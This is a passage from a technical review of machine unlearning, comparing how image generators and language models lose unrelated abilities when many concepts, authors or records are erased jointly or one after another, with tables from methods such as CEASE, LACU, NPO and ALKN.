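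The two tables don't establish that the 2,022 extra targets caused ETC's fall from 89 to 69 percent. One table uses a detector and the other uses people, and the permitted celebrities are different. By the automated judge's count, ETC would have improved. SAFREE scored about 90 percent for permitted celebrities in both tables, which suggests that people weren't simply stricter than the detector. But SAFREE hardly changes the model, and one such method is a weak basis for converting one scale into the other.

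Different laboratories also report different results for what looks like the same task. With 50 celebrities erased, Li and colleagues reported that SPEED kept 88.5 percent of permitted celebrities and UCE kept 31.9 percent, while Seo and colleagues reported 73.8 and 1.4 percent. Seo and colleagues count a permitted celebrity only if the detector is at least 90 percent confident, which may explain part of the difference. It can't explain all of it, because MACE scored about 84 percent in both studies. The settings used for each edit probably matter a great deal.

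### Overcome or moved elsewhere?

After 2,072 erasures, ETC's COCO scores were almost the same as the original model's, with an FID of 13.96 against 14.04 and a CLIP score of 31.28 against 31.34. MACE's FID was 88.34. ETC prevented the general collapse seen in earlier attempts. The remaining damage was to other celebrities, artists and characters, the permitted concepts closest to the targets.

That damage could be the sum of many small, separate losses rather than interference. If erasing each of the 949 celebrities lowered the score for permitted ones by only 0.02 points, the total loss would be about 19 points, which would explain nearly the whole gap between ETC and SAFREE. No practical test could detect a loss of 0.02 points from a single erasure, so at this scale we can't measure the individual losses that the definition of interference adds up. Testing the same permitted concepts after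 erasing 250, 500, 1,000 and 2,000 targets would at least show whether the losses accelerate.

Seo and colleagues tested only the two sizes on this model, and they changed the method between them. MoEraser grew from 5.5 million parameters to 75 million, and the region that counted as the target became narrower, which protects neighbouring concepts but weakens erasure somewhat. The larger capacity may have kept the prohibitions from interfering with each other. The comparison of different kinds of module slightly favoured the mixture of experts, but it used only 50 targets, so it doesn't show how much the experts help with thousands.

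The study also didn't test some of the concepts most likely to be damaged. It reported no results for broad words such as "person" or "painting", although SuPLoRA's experiments suggest that erasing a long list of celebrities could damage "person". It also didn't separate permitted celebrities who resemble a target from those who don't, so an average over 325 people could hide severe damage to a few dozen lookalikes. ETC protects samples taken from the edge of each target's distribution, but not a permitted person whose embedding falls nearer the middle.

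Nearly all these results come from Stable Diffusion 1.4, a model from 2022. The main exception is a second user study by Seo and colleagues, who erased 515 concepts from the newer Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large. ETC again did best, keeping 69 to 74 percent of permitted concepts in the three domains. But participants still recognised 23 percent of the erased celebrities and 28 percent of the erased styles. These rates were about twice those on the older model, even though the list of erased concepts was only a quarter as long.

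## Erasing concepts from an image generator one after another

Applying each new erasure request to the already edited model takes less computation than redoing the whole list of prohibitions, but it often works poorly. When MACE erased a hundred people jointly, 80 percent of permitted celebrities remained recognisable. George, Murata and colleagues (2026) applied MACE sequentially in *Locality-Aware Continual Unlearning for Diffusion Models*, and after five targets the model drew only 3 percent of unrelated concepts correctly.

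### Two targets, jointly and in turn

A toy case shows how erasing concepts one after another can do worse than erasing them together. Suppose each embedding has two numbers, and erasing a target means raising one row's output for it by exactly 1. The targets are at (1, 0) and (0.6, 0.8). The shortest single update that raises both outputs by 1 is (1, 0.5).

When the targets are edited in sequence, the shortest update for the first is (1, 0). This also raises the second target's output by 0.6, so the second edit has to add only 0.4, and the shortest way to do that is (0.24, 0.32). The two edits sum to (1.24, 0.32), which changes the second target's output by the intended 1 but the first's by 1.24, because the second edit had no term to hold the first in place. The total update is also longer than the joint one, 1.28 against 1.12, so it tends to disturb other concepts more.

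In sequential editing of a real model, each step starts from the current weights and tries to preserve the current outputs for retained concepts, including any errors from earlier steps. The anchor can also drift. If earlier edits have distorted the output for "person", the next edit redirects the celebrity it is erasing to the distorted version.

### Single edits and pairs of edits

*Continual Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models by Suppressing Cross-Edit Interference* derives how such errors add up and introduces a method, CEASE, to limit them. The derivation covers closed-form edits to the value matrices, with one target per step. Each edit then has rank one, which means that it is a column multiplied by a row:

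Δᵢ = αᵢβᵢᵀ.

For a prompt embedding c, edit i adds αᵢ·(βᵢᵀc) to the layer's output. The number βᵢᵀc is how strongly the prompt activates the edit, and αᵢ is the direction in which the edit pushes the output. For a prompt unrelated to any target, the ideal push is zero. After N edits, its squared length is

‖Σᵢ Δᵢc‖² = Σᵢ (βᵢᵀc)²·‖αᵢ‖² + Σᵢ≠ⱼ (βᵢᵀc)(αᵢᵀαⱼ)(βⱼᵀc).

The paper calls this quantity accumulated update noise. For a prompt that names a target, the paper subtracts the squared push produced by that target's own edit, because that push is intended. The first sum has N terms, one for each edit, and the second has N(N − 1), one for each ordered pair of edits.

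If each single term is 1 and each pair term is 0.01, ten edits give 10 from the single terms and 0.9 from the 90 pair terms. A hundred edits give 100 from the single terms and 99 from the pair terms, and a thousand would give 1,000 and 9,990.

Pair terms are negative when two edits push the output in opposite directions. If each were −0.01, a hundred edits would give 100 − 99 = 1, the same noise as a single edit. The noise can therefore grow as fast as the number of pairs, but whether it does depends on the signs and sizes of the overlaps.

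Even positive pair terms do not prove interference, because the formula gives the squared length of the push. In the example, one edit gives a push of length 1, ten edits give √10.9 = 3.3, and a hundred give √199 = 14.1. The most a hundred edits could give is 100, the sum of the separate pushes, if they all pushed in the same direction. The combined harm can exceed the sum of the separate harms only if pictures deteriorate more than in proportion to how far the output moves.

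Lee and colleagues give some reason to expect this. They approximate the change in the loss on retained concepts by a bound,

|L(θ\*) − L(θ)| ≤ ‖∇L(θ)‖·‖θ\* − θ‖ + ½·‖H‖·‖θ\* − θ‖²,

where θ stands for the original weights, θ\* for the edited ones and H for the curvature of the loss. The second term grows with the square of the distance. When they perturbed the weights at random, the loss was nearly flat close to the original and curved more sharply farther away. An edit that is harmless to a fresh model could thus hurt one that has already drifted, although random perturbations may not behave like erasures.

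They also found that as they gradually moved the weights from the original to the edited values, pictures of the target stayed the same over a long stretch, and then the target suddenly disappeared from them. Permitted concepts may have similar thresholds, as in the earlier example of the mule.

### The shared anchor

Most methods redirect every celebrity to the same anchor, such as "person", and the CEASE derivation identifies this as a second source of noise. Write c\* for the anchor's embedding and split any prompt into a part along it and a remainder perpendicular to it:

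c = s·c\* + c⊥.

The prompt's activation of edit i becomes s·(βᵢᵀc\*) + βᵢᵀc⊥. The first term uses the same direction c\* at every step, so these contributions can add up for any prompt that contains some of the anchor. A prompt for a man riding a horse presumably contains a fair amount of "person", so each celebrity erased could add a little noise to it.

CEASE adds two constraints to SPEED, the null-space method. The first requires every edit to leave the anchor's output unchanged, so βᵢᵀc\* = 0 and all terms involving the anchor vanish. The second adds up the past edits, finds the sum's main output directions, and removes them from the new update. It applies only when the past edits noticeably affect the current target. Perfect removal would make αᵢᵀαⱼ zero for every pair, leaving only the N single terms, but removal can't be perfect because past edits that cancel out are missing from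 the sum. Discarding part of an update also weakens the new erasure.

Lee and colleagues found that redirecting targets to the same anchor produces highly correlated changes in the weights. They suggest that sharing an anchor may help by confining the changes to a smaller part of the model. In a long sequence, the correlation could also be a drawback, because correlated changes tend to add up instead of cancelling.

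### A hundred celebrities in sequence

The main experiment in *Continual Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models by Suppressing Cross-Edit Interference* erased 100 celebrities from Stable Diffusion 1.4, one per step. It then used a visual question-answering model to identify the people in images of those celebrities and of 100 permitted ones. The last two columns of the table use 1,000 unrelated captions from COCO. FID here measures the distance from the unedited model's images, so that model scores 0. The values therefore aren't comparable with the COCO scores reported for joint erasure.

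| Method | Erased celebrities recognised (%) | Permitted celebrities recognised (%) | COCO FID | COCO CLIP score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited model | 88.0 | 70.6 | 0 | 26.52 |
| CEASE | 3.5 | 65.9 | 46.2 | 26.24 |
| SPEED | 0.3 | 54.4 | 107.2 | 22.14 |
| ESD | 23.0 | 12.9 | 61.5 | 21.96 |
| Sculpting Memory | 1.0 | 0.3 | 47.5 | 25.26 |
| Concept Ablation | 0.0 | 0.0 | 50.7 | 24.26 |
| UCE | 0.0 | 0.0 | 241.4 | 13.15 |
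| Gradient projection | 0.0 | 0.0 | 303.9 | 14.15 |
| RECE | 0.0 | 0.0 | 616.5 | 16.28 |

Lee and colleagues add gradient projection to Concept Ablation to remove from each update the components that would affect similar concepts. Sculpting Memory trains only a changing subset of the weights and copies the previous model's behaviour elsewhere.

Four methods remove the erased celebrities perfectly but also lose every permitted one. UCE, RECE and gradient projection produce only noise or black images for any prompt. The failure is harder to detect in Concept Ablation and Sculpting Memory because their pictures of ordinary scenes are about as close to the original as those from CEASE. Sculpting Memory's images are also still photorealistic, but a prompt for a permitted celebrity no longer produces that person.

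An image generator that collapses into producing noise can score well on erasure. A lower CLIP score, meaning a weaker match between image and prompt, counts as better erasure, and noise matches a celebrity's name less well than a portrait of a stranger does. For prompts that name an erased celebrity, the CLIP score is 13.55 with UCE and 21.54 with CEASE.

In *Continual Data Unlearning in Diffusion Models via Transition-based Regularization*, Jeong, Kim and colleagues (2026) removed 48 memorised training pictures from Stable Diffusion one after another. They counted a deletion as successful only if image quality remained acceptable. Of all the methods tested, gradient ascent produced images that least resembled the deleted pictures, but its success rate was 0 percent because the images were too degraded to meet this requirement.

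SPEED's results in the celebrity table fit the null-space argument. SPEED keeps far more permitted celebrities than Concept Ablation but damages ordinary scenes more. The permitted celebrities appear to be the ones SPEED and CEASE explicitly protect, so the damage would fall mainly on content they don't protect. Celebrities who are neither erased nor protected may therefore fare worse than the 54.4 and 65.9 percent suggest.

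It is hard to tell how much of this damage comes from erasing concepts in sequence, because the CEASE researchers did not also erase them all at once for comparison. In Li and colleagues' joint test with 100 celebrities, SPEED's score on permitted celebrities fell about 4 points from 90, compared with 16 points from 71 here. But the recognition tests differ, and the CEASE researchers ran SPEED without the filter that shortens its retain set, though Li and colleagues had found that filter helpful.

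### Which constraint does the work

Testing the two constraints separately gives a surprising answer.

| Constraints added to SPEED | Erased recognised (%) | Permitted recognised (%) | COCO FID |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.3 | 54.4 | 107.2 |
| Avoid past output directions | 1.5 | 63.7 | 59.7 |
| Keep the anchor fixed | 3.5 | 65.2 | 48.6 |
| Both | 3.5 | 65.9 | 46.2 |

Fixing the anchor recovers 10.8 of the 11.5 points that CEASE gains on permitted celebrities. Avoiding past directions as well adds only 0.7 points, which could be chance. Interactions between pairs of edits still matter, because they also make up most of the anchor's contribution, as every edit responds to the same embedding. Either constraint removes these interactions, which would explain why each works well alone and the second adds little. Most of the harmful pairs in this sequence seem to clash through "person".

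The paper's noise measure only partly supports this explanation. SPEED's noise grows steadily over the sequence on both COCO prompts and "person", while CEASE keeps it near zero on "person". The measure doesn't single out UCE on COCO prompts, but on "person" UCE's noise is about a thousand times that of CEASE. A corrupted anchor could therefore partly explain UCE's ruined pictures. The measure also omits the key matrices, which UCE edits too. The researchers acknowledge that it can't rank methods by itself, and several other methods also have less noise than CEASE but produce worse pictures.

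### Styles, objects and other versions of the model

SPEED did much worse in the same paper's run with 100 artistic styles than it did with celebrities. Its CLIP score for permitted styles fell from 28.20 to 15.75, and its COCO FID reached 188.8. CEASE kept a CLIP score of 25.66 for permitted styles and had a COCO FID of 50.3. The paper reports this as a 73 percent reduction in FID from SPEED, which it describes as the strongest earlier method. Sculpting Memory had a lower FID than either, at 42.5, but its CLIP score for permitted styles was only 21.43.

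In a test with 100 objects and characters, CLIP recognised the permitted ones in 71.0 percent of CEASE's pictures and 66.2 percent of SPEED's, compared with 78.6 percent of the original model's. SPEED erased its targets more thoroughly, leaving 5.7 percent recognisable, compared with 11.8 percent for CEASE. With ESD, 28.9 percent of the erased objects and 27.7 percent of the permitted ones remained recognisable, so it weakened both groups about equally.

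The ranking changes in Stable Diffusion 2.1, where SPEED beats CEASE on celebrities. SPEED leaves 12.2 percent of the erased ones recognisable, against 34.2 percent for CEASE, and keeps 72.0 percent of the permitted ones, against 69.6 percent. UCE keeps 68.2 percent of permitted celebrities, down from 75.6 percent before erasure, but leaves nearly half of the erased ones recognisable. Embeddings in this version have 1,024 numbers instead of 768, so a retain set of the same size leaves more free directions, which may be why the closed-form methods work better here. However, UCE still keeps only 19.8 percent of permitted objects.

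ESD left 79.2 percent of the celebrities it was meant to erase recognisable in Stable Diffusion 1.5, compared with 23.0 percent in version 1.4, which has the same architecture. Details of the training may therefore matter as much as the choice of method.

### Six, ten and twelve targets

Shorter sequences make it possible to see whether each edit does more damage than the last. George and colleagues erased ten varied targets from Stable Diffusion 1.5, including Pikachu, Brad Pitt, apples and Van Gogh's style. They compared their own method, LACU, with twelve existing ones by measuring the share of pictures that showed the requested concept after one, five and ten erasures. The original model scored 89 percent. All figures in the table are percentages.

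| Method | Unrelated concepts after 1 | After 5 | After 10 | Related concepts after 10 | Targets removed after 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MACE | 83 | 3 | 2 | 3 | 97 |
| ESD-x | 77 | 28 | 8 | 9 | 96 |
| Concept Ablation | 84 | 64 | 34 | 34 | 90 |
| Gradient projection | 85 | 78 | 71 | 61 | 83 |
| DUGE | 85 | 80 | 73 | 62 | 74 |
| LACU | 89 | 87 | 87 | 72 | 90 |

These figures give a rough estimate of interference. MACE loses 6 points after the first erasure, so it would lose about 30 after five if the erasures were independent. It loses 86, which is 56 more than that. Concept Ablation loses 5 points after the first erasure and 25 after five, as addition predicts, and 55 after ten, slightly more than the expected 50. ESD-x also loses about what addition predicts after five. DUGE, an earlier method designed for sequences, loses 9 points after five, less than the 20 that addition predicts.

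So a bad result after ten edits can come from accumulated collateral damage, with little or no interference. The estimate is crude because George and colleagues did not erase all ten targets separately. They averaged their figures over five random orders, so the first-step result covers at most five of the targets. Further losses also don't show once scores are near zero, but that means MACE's excess is, if anything, underestimated.

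Cheng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Compensation-free Machine Unlearning in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*, also found a decline that did not accelerate. They erased six styles in turn from a model fine-tuned for UnlearnCanvas, a benchmark of styles and objects. Their method, MiM-MU, trains the model to treat a prompt naming the target as the original model treats an empty prompt. Average accuracy on permitted styles and objects was 90.90 percent after the first erasure, then fell to 86.56, 80.58, 77.27, 70.34 and 67.47 percent. With SalUn, which trains on permitted data to repair the damage, accuracy fell from 85.43 to 60.19 percent, and some erased styles partly returned.

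According to Lee and colleagues, the fine-tuned model generates the benchmark's concepts with more than 98 percent accuracy before any editing. The first erasure with MiM-MU therefore lowered accuracy by about 7 points, and later ones lowered it by an average of just under 5 points each. Neither method shows interference over six styles, but the loss is still serious. Cheng and colleagues report that earlier tests on the benchmark found no method that kept performing well as concepts were erased one after another.

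On the same benchmark, Lee and colleagues erased twelve styles or twelve objects in sequence. Retention of other concepts fell most within the erased concept's own domain, and among styles it fell more the closer a style's text embedding was to the erased style's. Gradient projection helped most with the styles closest to the erased one. Among the general-purpose remedies, erasing each concept from a fresh copy of the model and then merging the copies gave the best overall retention. Erasing six celebrities in sequence also degraded the model, both with Concept Ablation and with ESD on the larger SDXL.

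Success on short sequences of erasures is weak evidence of success on long ones. In George and colleagues' test, gradient projection kept 71 percent of unrelated concepts after ten erasures, and Sculpting Memory kept 67 percent. In the CEASE experiments, after a hundred celebrities were erased, both methods had lost almost every celebrity they were meant to keep. The tests and training settings differ, but hardly enough to explain such a large gap.

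Not every long sequence ends in collapse. When Jeong and colleagues used a method called ReTrack to delete individual training pictures from a face generator, the generator's FID was 31.5 after 50 deletions and 27.4 after 100, in separate runs with different pictures. ReTrack redirects each deleted picture towards similar retained ones, so every step also trains the generator on permitted content. Removing one photograph is also a much smaller task than removing a person from everything the model can draw.

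LACU also rehearses permitted content, choosing concepts close to the target. It replaces the fixed anchor with a substitute for each prompt, meant to keep the scene. For example, "a sliced apple on a wooden cutting board" might become "a sliced red fruit on a wooden cutting board". From several candidates, LACU picks the one for which the current model's noise predictions differ least from those for the original prompt, so that the model needs to change less.

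When a fixed anchor replaced LACU's own selection, accuracy on related concepts fell from 88 percent after one erasure to 41 percent after ten. With LACU's selection, it fell from 84 to 74 percent, so a test with one target would have favoured the fixed anchor. The variants may also differ in which neighbours they rehearse, so the anchor may not explain the whole reversal, but the result fits the CEASE finding that a shared anchor does harm through repeated use.

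### Order effects

An order effect is a difference in results between sequences that erase the same targets with the same method but in different orders. A sequence doing worse than a joint edit therefore doesn't show that order matters. One kind of test shuffles the targets, and another compares orders that group similar targets, such as nine birds in a row, with orders that spread them out.

Order matters because each step computes its update from weights that the earlier steps have changed. If the updates were fixed in advance, their sum would be the same in any order. Reversing the two-number example gives edits of (0.6, 0.8) and (0.4, 0), which sum to (1, 0.8). The second target then overshoots to 1.24 and the first is exact. An unlisted concept at (0, 1) moves by 0.8, compared with 0.32 in the original order. The average overshoot of the two targets and the length of the total update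 are the same in both orders, so a test that measured only those would find no order effect.

Fixed anchors can cause a more obvious effect. Suppose a developer maps "apple" to "orange" and later has to prohibit oranges. Prompts for apples may still produce oranges, because the new edit applies to the word "orange". If the developer had prohibited oranges first, "apple" would have been mapped to the replacement for "orange". George and colleagues point out a related failure, in which a fixed mapping redirects a new target to itself. LACU avoids this by choosing new substitutes at every step.

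*Continual Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models by Suppressing Cross-Edit Interference* tested the effect of order by using five random orders of the 100 celebrities. The results hardly varied, with a COCO FID of 46.3 (standard deviation 0.7) and a CLIP score for permitted celebrities of 31.57 (standard deviation 0.08). The researchers fixed the random seed for editing, so the order was the main thing that changed.

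That result is reassuring about CEASE but is little evidence about other methods. CEASE is designed to stop edits from affecting one another, so it should be among the least sensitive to order. The researchers didn't shuffle the targets for SPEED, UCE or any other competitor. They also don't report recognition rates for the five orders. All the scores are averages over many concepts, so they could hide a change in which celebrities get worse results.

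Jeong and colleagues compared methods by deleting the same 30 memorised pictures from Stable Diffusion 1.4 in five different orders. SISS, an earlier method, succeeded on an average of 74.67 percent of the pictures, with a standard deviation of 14.64 points, or between four and five pictures. ReTrack averaged 85.33 percent, with a standard deviation of 9.31. Their own method, which penalises later updates for reversing earlier deletions, averaged 90.67 percent, with a standard deviation of 2.79.

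This is the best evidence here that order can matter a lot for some methods, but it concerns single pictures rather than concepts. Part of the spread may also come from randomness in training, which repeated runs of one order would have measured. With 48 pictures and three orders, SISS had a standard deviation of only 4.17 points and a higher success rate of 87.50 percent, so five orders of 30 pictures don't give a very precise estimate of either number.

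The other sequential studies add almost nothing on this point. George and colleagues average over their five orders without giving the spread in their main results, and Lee and colleagues use one random sequence for each kind of target. None of these experiments deliberately places similar targets next to each other. Doing so might help, because erasing one bird partly erases the next, or it might damage the remaining birds until the model can no longer draw them.

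## Removing many bodies of text and fact from a language model

Language models show the same difference between removing targets together and removing them in turn. Yuan, Pang and colleagues (2024), in *A Closer Look at Machine Unlearning for Large Language Models*, used negative preference optimisation to remove facts about 20 invented authors from a chat model. The model stayed usable when they removed all 20 at once, but when they removed two at a time, it became almost useless within a few rounds, before all 20 were gone. This happens partly because of the objectives that developers use to make a model forget.

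### Objectives with and without a floor

Suppose the forget set consists of questions x with answers y, and the model gives each answer the probability p(y|x). Gradient ascent minimises

L_GA = average of log p(y|x) over the forget set.

Gradient ascent lowers the logarithm of an answer's probability, which has no lower limit. Cutting the probability from one in a million to one in two million lowers the loss as much as cutting it from certainty to one half, so the loss can always fall further. The push against a token also grows as the token becomes less likely. For a single token with probability p, training pushes the token's score down in proportion to 1 − p. This factor is 0.01 for a token that the model knows almost by heart (p = 0.99), 0.5 when p has fallen to one half, and nearly 1 once the token is practically gone. Ordinary training has the same factor but moves p towards 1, so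 its push weakens as it succeeds.

Wuerkaixi, Wang and colleagues (2025) study gradient ascent on logistic regression, a much simpler model than a language model, in *Adaptive Localization of Knowledge Negation for Continual LLM Unlearning*. They prove that when the examples have little in common, the gradient never drops below a fixed positive value and the loss falls without end.

Aiming for the lowest loss is also a mistake. In *De-attribute to Forget for LLM Unlearning*, Lu, Pan and colleagues (2026) compare three answers to a question about an invented author by their log-likelihood under the original model. The original model's own answer scores −0.01. A fluent but wrong answer from a model retrained without the author scores −1.00. The word "keen" repeated many times scores −1.50, so the gibberish ranks best under an objective that seeks the lowest value.

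Negative preference optimisation (NPO) adds a brake. It compares p with p_ref, the probability under a frozen reference copy of the model from before unlearning, and minimises

L_NPO = −(2/β) · average of log σ(−β·log(p/p_ref)),

where σ(t) = 1/(1 + e^(−t)) and β sets how soon the brake acts. If r stands for p/p_ref, the gradient is that of gradient ascent multiplied by

w = 2r^β / (1 + r^β).

At the start r and w are both 1, so NPO begins exactly like gradient ascent. Suppose an answer has 20 tokens and each becomes ten times less probable. Then r is 10⁻²⁰, and with β = 0.1, a common setting, w is about 0.02, so the push has almost stopped. According to Ren and colleagues, theory shows that NPO drifts away from the original model exponentially more slowly than gradient ascent does.

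Training on "I don't know" answers gives the model something definite to say. For each question in the forget set, the developer draws a refusal y′ at random from a list of 100 and minimises

L_IDK = average of −log p(y′|x).

This loss can't go below zero, so it doesn't diverge. But the model also starts refusing questions about permitted authors, because they look much like questions about forbidden ones.

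A retain-set term is supposed to prevent such damage. One version continues ordinary training on the retain set, minimising the average of −log p(y|x) there. Another minimises the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far the model's predictions on the retain set have moved from those of the reference copy. Yuan and colleagues found that neither does enough against spreading refusals. Refusal training hardly lowers the probability of the correct answer. It raises the probability of "I don't know" until that overtakes the answer, and a term that only protects the answer misses this. Their remedy, answer preservation, penalises the model whenever a refusal gains on the correct answer to a retained question:

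L_AP = −(1/β) · average of log σ(−β·log(p(y′|x)/p(y|x))).

Yuan and colleagues also propose a different forgetting objective, maximum entropy, which trains the model to spread its predictions for the forget set evenly over the whole vocabulary. This objective has a floor too, reached when the spread is perfectly even.

Task vectors avoid gradient ascent altogether. The developer first trains a copy of the model to know the forget set even better, then moves the original weights in the opposite direction:

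θ_new = θ − λ(θ_ft − θ),

where θ stands for the original weights, θ_ft for those of the copy, and λ for the size of the step.

### Counting authors and counting tokens

TOFU, the benchmark behind the opening example, varies the number of people to forget. It has 200 fictitious authors with 20 questions and answers each. A developer trains a model on all of them, then removes 2, 10 or 20 authors (1, 5 or 10 percent). Because the authors don't exist, training another copy without the removed ones shows how a model with no information about them would answer.

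In Yuan and colleagues' joint runs, the model kept acceptable utility under every method when two authors were removed. With 10 or 20 authors, the gradient ascent variants reduced the model's utility early in training, although continued training on the retain set later restored some of it. Ordinary refusal training made the model increasingly ignorant as the forget set grew. Maximum entropy and answer preservation performed well at all three sizes. A larger forget set also means more training steps in each pass through the data, so the number of authors may not be the only cause of the decline.

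In *MUSE*, Lee, Huang and colleagues (2024) varied the amount of text to be removed. They trained a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model on BBC news articles, then tried to remove a forget set of 0.8 million tokens. The scores, from 0 to 100, measure how much the model's words overlap with the correct ones.

| Method | Repeats forgotten articles | Answers questions on forgotten articles | Answers questions on retained articles |
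|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 58.4 | 63.9 | 55.2 |
| Retrained without the articles | 20.8 | 33.1 | 55.0 |
| Gradient ascent | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Gradient ascent + retain training | 4.9 | 31.0 | 27.3 |
| Gradient ascent + KL term | 27.4 | 50.2 | 44.8 |
| NPO | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| NPO + retain training | 1.2 | 54.6 | 40.5 |
| NPO + KL term | 26.9 | 49.0 | 45.4 |
| Task vectors | 57.2 | 66.2 | 55.8 |

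Gradient ascent and NPO without a retain term destroy the model in a single request. Task vectors preserve it by forgetting almost nothing.

Lee and colleagues then enlarged the forget set in steps to 3.3 million tokens, starting from the original model each time. Utility fell as the set grew. In a separate test, they split the 3.3 million tokens into four parts and removed them one after another, and utility fell markedly with the number of removal requests. Without a retain term, gradient ascent and NPO already score zero on utility after 0.8 million tokens, so only the versions with a retain term can show a further decline.

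As with the pages of a novel, more tokens do not necessarily mean more prohibitions. The news articles could count as one target (a newspaper's archive) or as thousands (one for each article). The four successive requests don't cover four different subjects either, because all the articles are BBC news and the researchers divided them at random. The first test therefore concerns the size of a removal and the second concerns repetition, but neither varies how many different things the model has to avoid.

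### Two authors at a time

Counting authors in TOFU is closer to counting prohibitions, because a person could reasonably ask a company to remove one author. Yuan and colleagues used TOFU to build three sequential tests, with ten rounds of 2 authors each, ten rounds of 10, and nine rounds of 20. The third test removed 180 of the 200 authors.

They tried seven existing combinations of a forgetting objective and a retain term. In the mildest test, which removed 20 authors in total, six of the seven fell to nearly zero utility at some point; the exception was refusal training with a retain term. Maximum entropy kept utility high in all three tests. Refusal training with answer preservation did so until the last few rounds of the longer tests, but its utility was near zero once 90 percent of the authors had been removed.

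The utility score exaggerates sudden failures because it is a harmonic mean of several measures on retained authors, real authors and facts about the world, so one very low measure pulls the whole score down. A model that scores near zero has failed on at least one measure, but may not have failed on all of them.

NPO collapses in a sequence of removals because each round uses the model produced by the previous round as its reference copy. Suppose removing the first two authors has already made the next author's answers a thousand times less probable. If r were measured against the original model, it would be 0.001 and the brake would already be lightly on. But r is measured against the damaged model, so it starts again at 1 and the push returns to full strength. Yuan and colleagues tested this by keeping the original model as the reference throughout, and utility stayed stable over all ten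 rounds. However, this requires the company to keep a copy of the model that still contains everything it promised to delete.

Some of the damage in the longest test comes from a shrinking retain set. Each round moves authors from the retain set to the forget set, so little retained data is left to train on by the end. With answer preservation, the model still answered questions about retained authors well, and the late decline was mostly in general knowledge. Much of that decline disappeared when Yuan and colleagues added unrelated instructions to keep the retain set at 2,000 examples or more. The early image-generator experiment with 1,000 artists had the same weakness.

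### The same amount of forgetting, reached in three ways

Wuerkaixi and colleagues provide the cleanest test of interference in a language model. They divided 20 TOFU authors into five groups of four and removed the groups with NPO and a retain term in three ways:

- in sequence, each group from the model left by the previous removal
- independently, each group from a fresh copy of the original model
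- jointly, all groups so far from the original model in one run

They adjusted the learning rates until the runs being compared had forgotten their targets to a similar degree, so that deeper forgetting could not be mistaken for interference.

The sequential run lost more utility on each group than the independent runs did, and the gap widened as the sequence continued. Interference is defined relative to the sum of the independent losses, so this is direct evidence of positive interference in sequential training. As groups were added, utility declined steeply under sequential removal but only mildly under joint removal. It is still unclear whether joint removal interferes at all, because a mild decline could equal the sum of the separate losses or fall below it.

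Wuerkaixi and colleagues also tested many methods for removing five groups in sequence from Phi-1.5, a small language model whose utility score was 0.524 before any removal. The table compares the utility lost after five groups with five times the loss after the first, which is the expected total if each group reduced utility equally. The forgetting score measures how much the model's answer overlaps with the correct one, and about 0.35 counts as sufficient forgetting. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains the model to favour a refusal over the original answer. ALKN is the researchers' own method.

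| Method | Forgetting score, first and fifth group | Utility after five groups | Loss predicted by addition | Actual loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent + retain training | 0.57, 0.10 | 0.08 | 0.24 | 0.44 |
| NPO + retain training | 0.38, 0.32 | 0.18 | 0.21 | 0.34 |
| NPO + KL term | 0.41, 0.37 | 0.28 | 0.25 | 0.24 |
| DPO + retain training | 0.45, 0.38 | 0.34 | 0.10 | 0.19 |
| Task vectors | 0.40, 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.21 | 0.23 |
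| ALKN | 0.37, 0.33 | 0.45 | 0.05 | 0.07 |

With NPO and retain training, the actual loss exceeds the prediction by 0.13, although forgetting was only slightly deeper at the end. This excess is more notable because the researchers halved the learning rate of existing methods after every group, so the fifth removal used a much lower rate than the first and still did three times the damage. Gradient ascent has a larger excess, but it also erased the fifth group far more thoroughly, which may explain much of the excess.

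Task vectors and NPO with a KL term lost about as much as simple addition predicts. Sequential removal can therefore do serious harm without causing interference. These comparisons are rough because the first group may not be typical and some of the apparent acceleration could come from the score, which is again a harmonic mean.

### Why a half-forgotten target is dangerous

The proposed mechanism, which Wuerkaixi and colleagues call cascading degradation, starts when removing one group of targets damages others that nobody has asked to remove yet. Before removing each group, they measured the probability the model assigned to that group's answers and found that earlier removals had already lowered it substantially. The next removal was then applied at full strength to answers the model had already partly forgotten.

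The factor 1 − p shows why this is harmful under gradient ascent. A token with p = 0.9 gets a push of 0.1. If an earlier removal has already lowered p to 0.5, the push starts at 0.5, five times as strong, even though less remains to be removed. Wuerkaixi and colleagues prove a version of this for logistic regression, in which removing one data set makes the later removal of a similar one change the model more than it would change a fresh copy.

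In the two-number example for image generators, each edit stopped once it reached a fixed output, so the first edit let the second be smaller. Gradient ascent has no such stopping point, so partial forgetting leads to a larger change.

ALKN builds on task vectors and tries to avoid this in three ways. It sets a weaker training goal for text that the model has already partly forgotten. It steers each removal towards weights that earlier removals left alone, and reduces the share of weights it trains from 100 percent at the start to 30 percent at the end. It also uses a lower learning rate for weights that earlier removals changed a lot. After five groups, the full method had a utility of 0.453. Without the weaker goals, utility was 0.335 and the forgetting score for the last group was 0.23 instead of 0.33, which means the model forgot more than necessary. Cascading degradation would produce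 this pattern. Utility was 0.389 without the selection of weights and 0.377 without the lower learning rate.

ALKN did less well on long passages of text. After it was used to remove three Harry Potter books in turn from Llama 2, the model's score on completing general sentences fell from 0.76 to 0.56. Its score on questions about the books' world that it was still supposed to answer fell from 0.69 to 0.46. After NPO with either retain term, the model scored zero on both.

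### Three hundred requests

*FIT to Forget* (Xu, Du and colleagues, 2026) extended the sequence to 300 requests, each for a single record. Its benchmark, PCH, has 600 short texts written by GPT-4o: 200 invented personal profiles, 200 imitations of copyrighted papers and code, and 200 pieces of harmful content such as rumours and hate speech. The researchers trained each model on all 600 and then removed half one by one.

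They score each model against one trained only on the retained records. For the retained records, let R be the geometric mean of three measures: the probability of the correct answer, its overlap with the model's answer, and the share of tokens predicted correctly. If R* is the same quantity for the comparison model, retained utility is

max(0, 1 − |R/R* − 1|).

A score of 1 means a perfect match. The forgetting score has the same form, so a model that has forgotten too much loses points on it too. A collapsed model gets zero on both, so gibberish doesn't count as successful removal.

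Removing one set of records with gradient ascent had little effect on Llama-3-8B, but when removals were made in sequence, accuracy on both forgotten and retained records fell sharply within 25 requests. This looks like strong interference, because 25 small drops in accuracy should add up to a modest one. The extra training could also explain part of the drop, since 25 requests involve about 25 times as much training on an unbounded objective.

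The table gives retained utility after 60, 180 and 300 requests.

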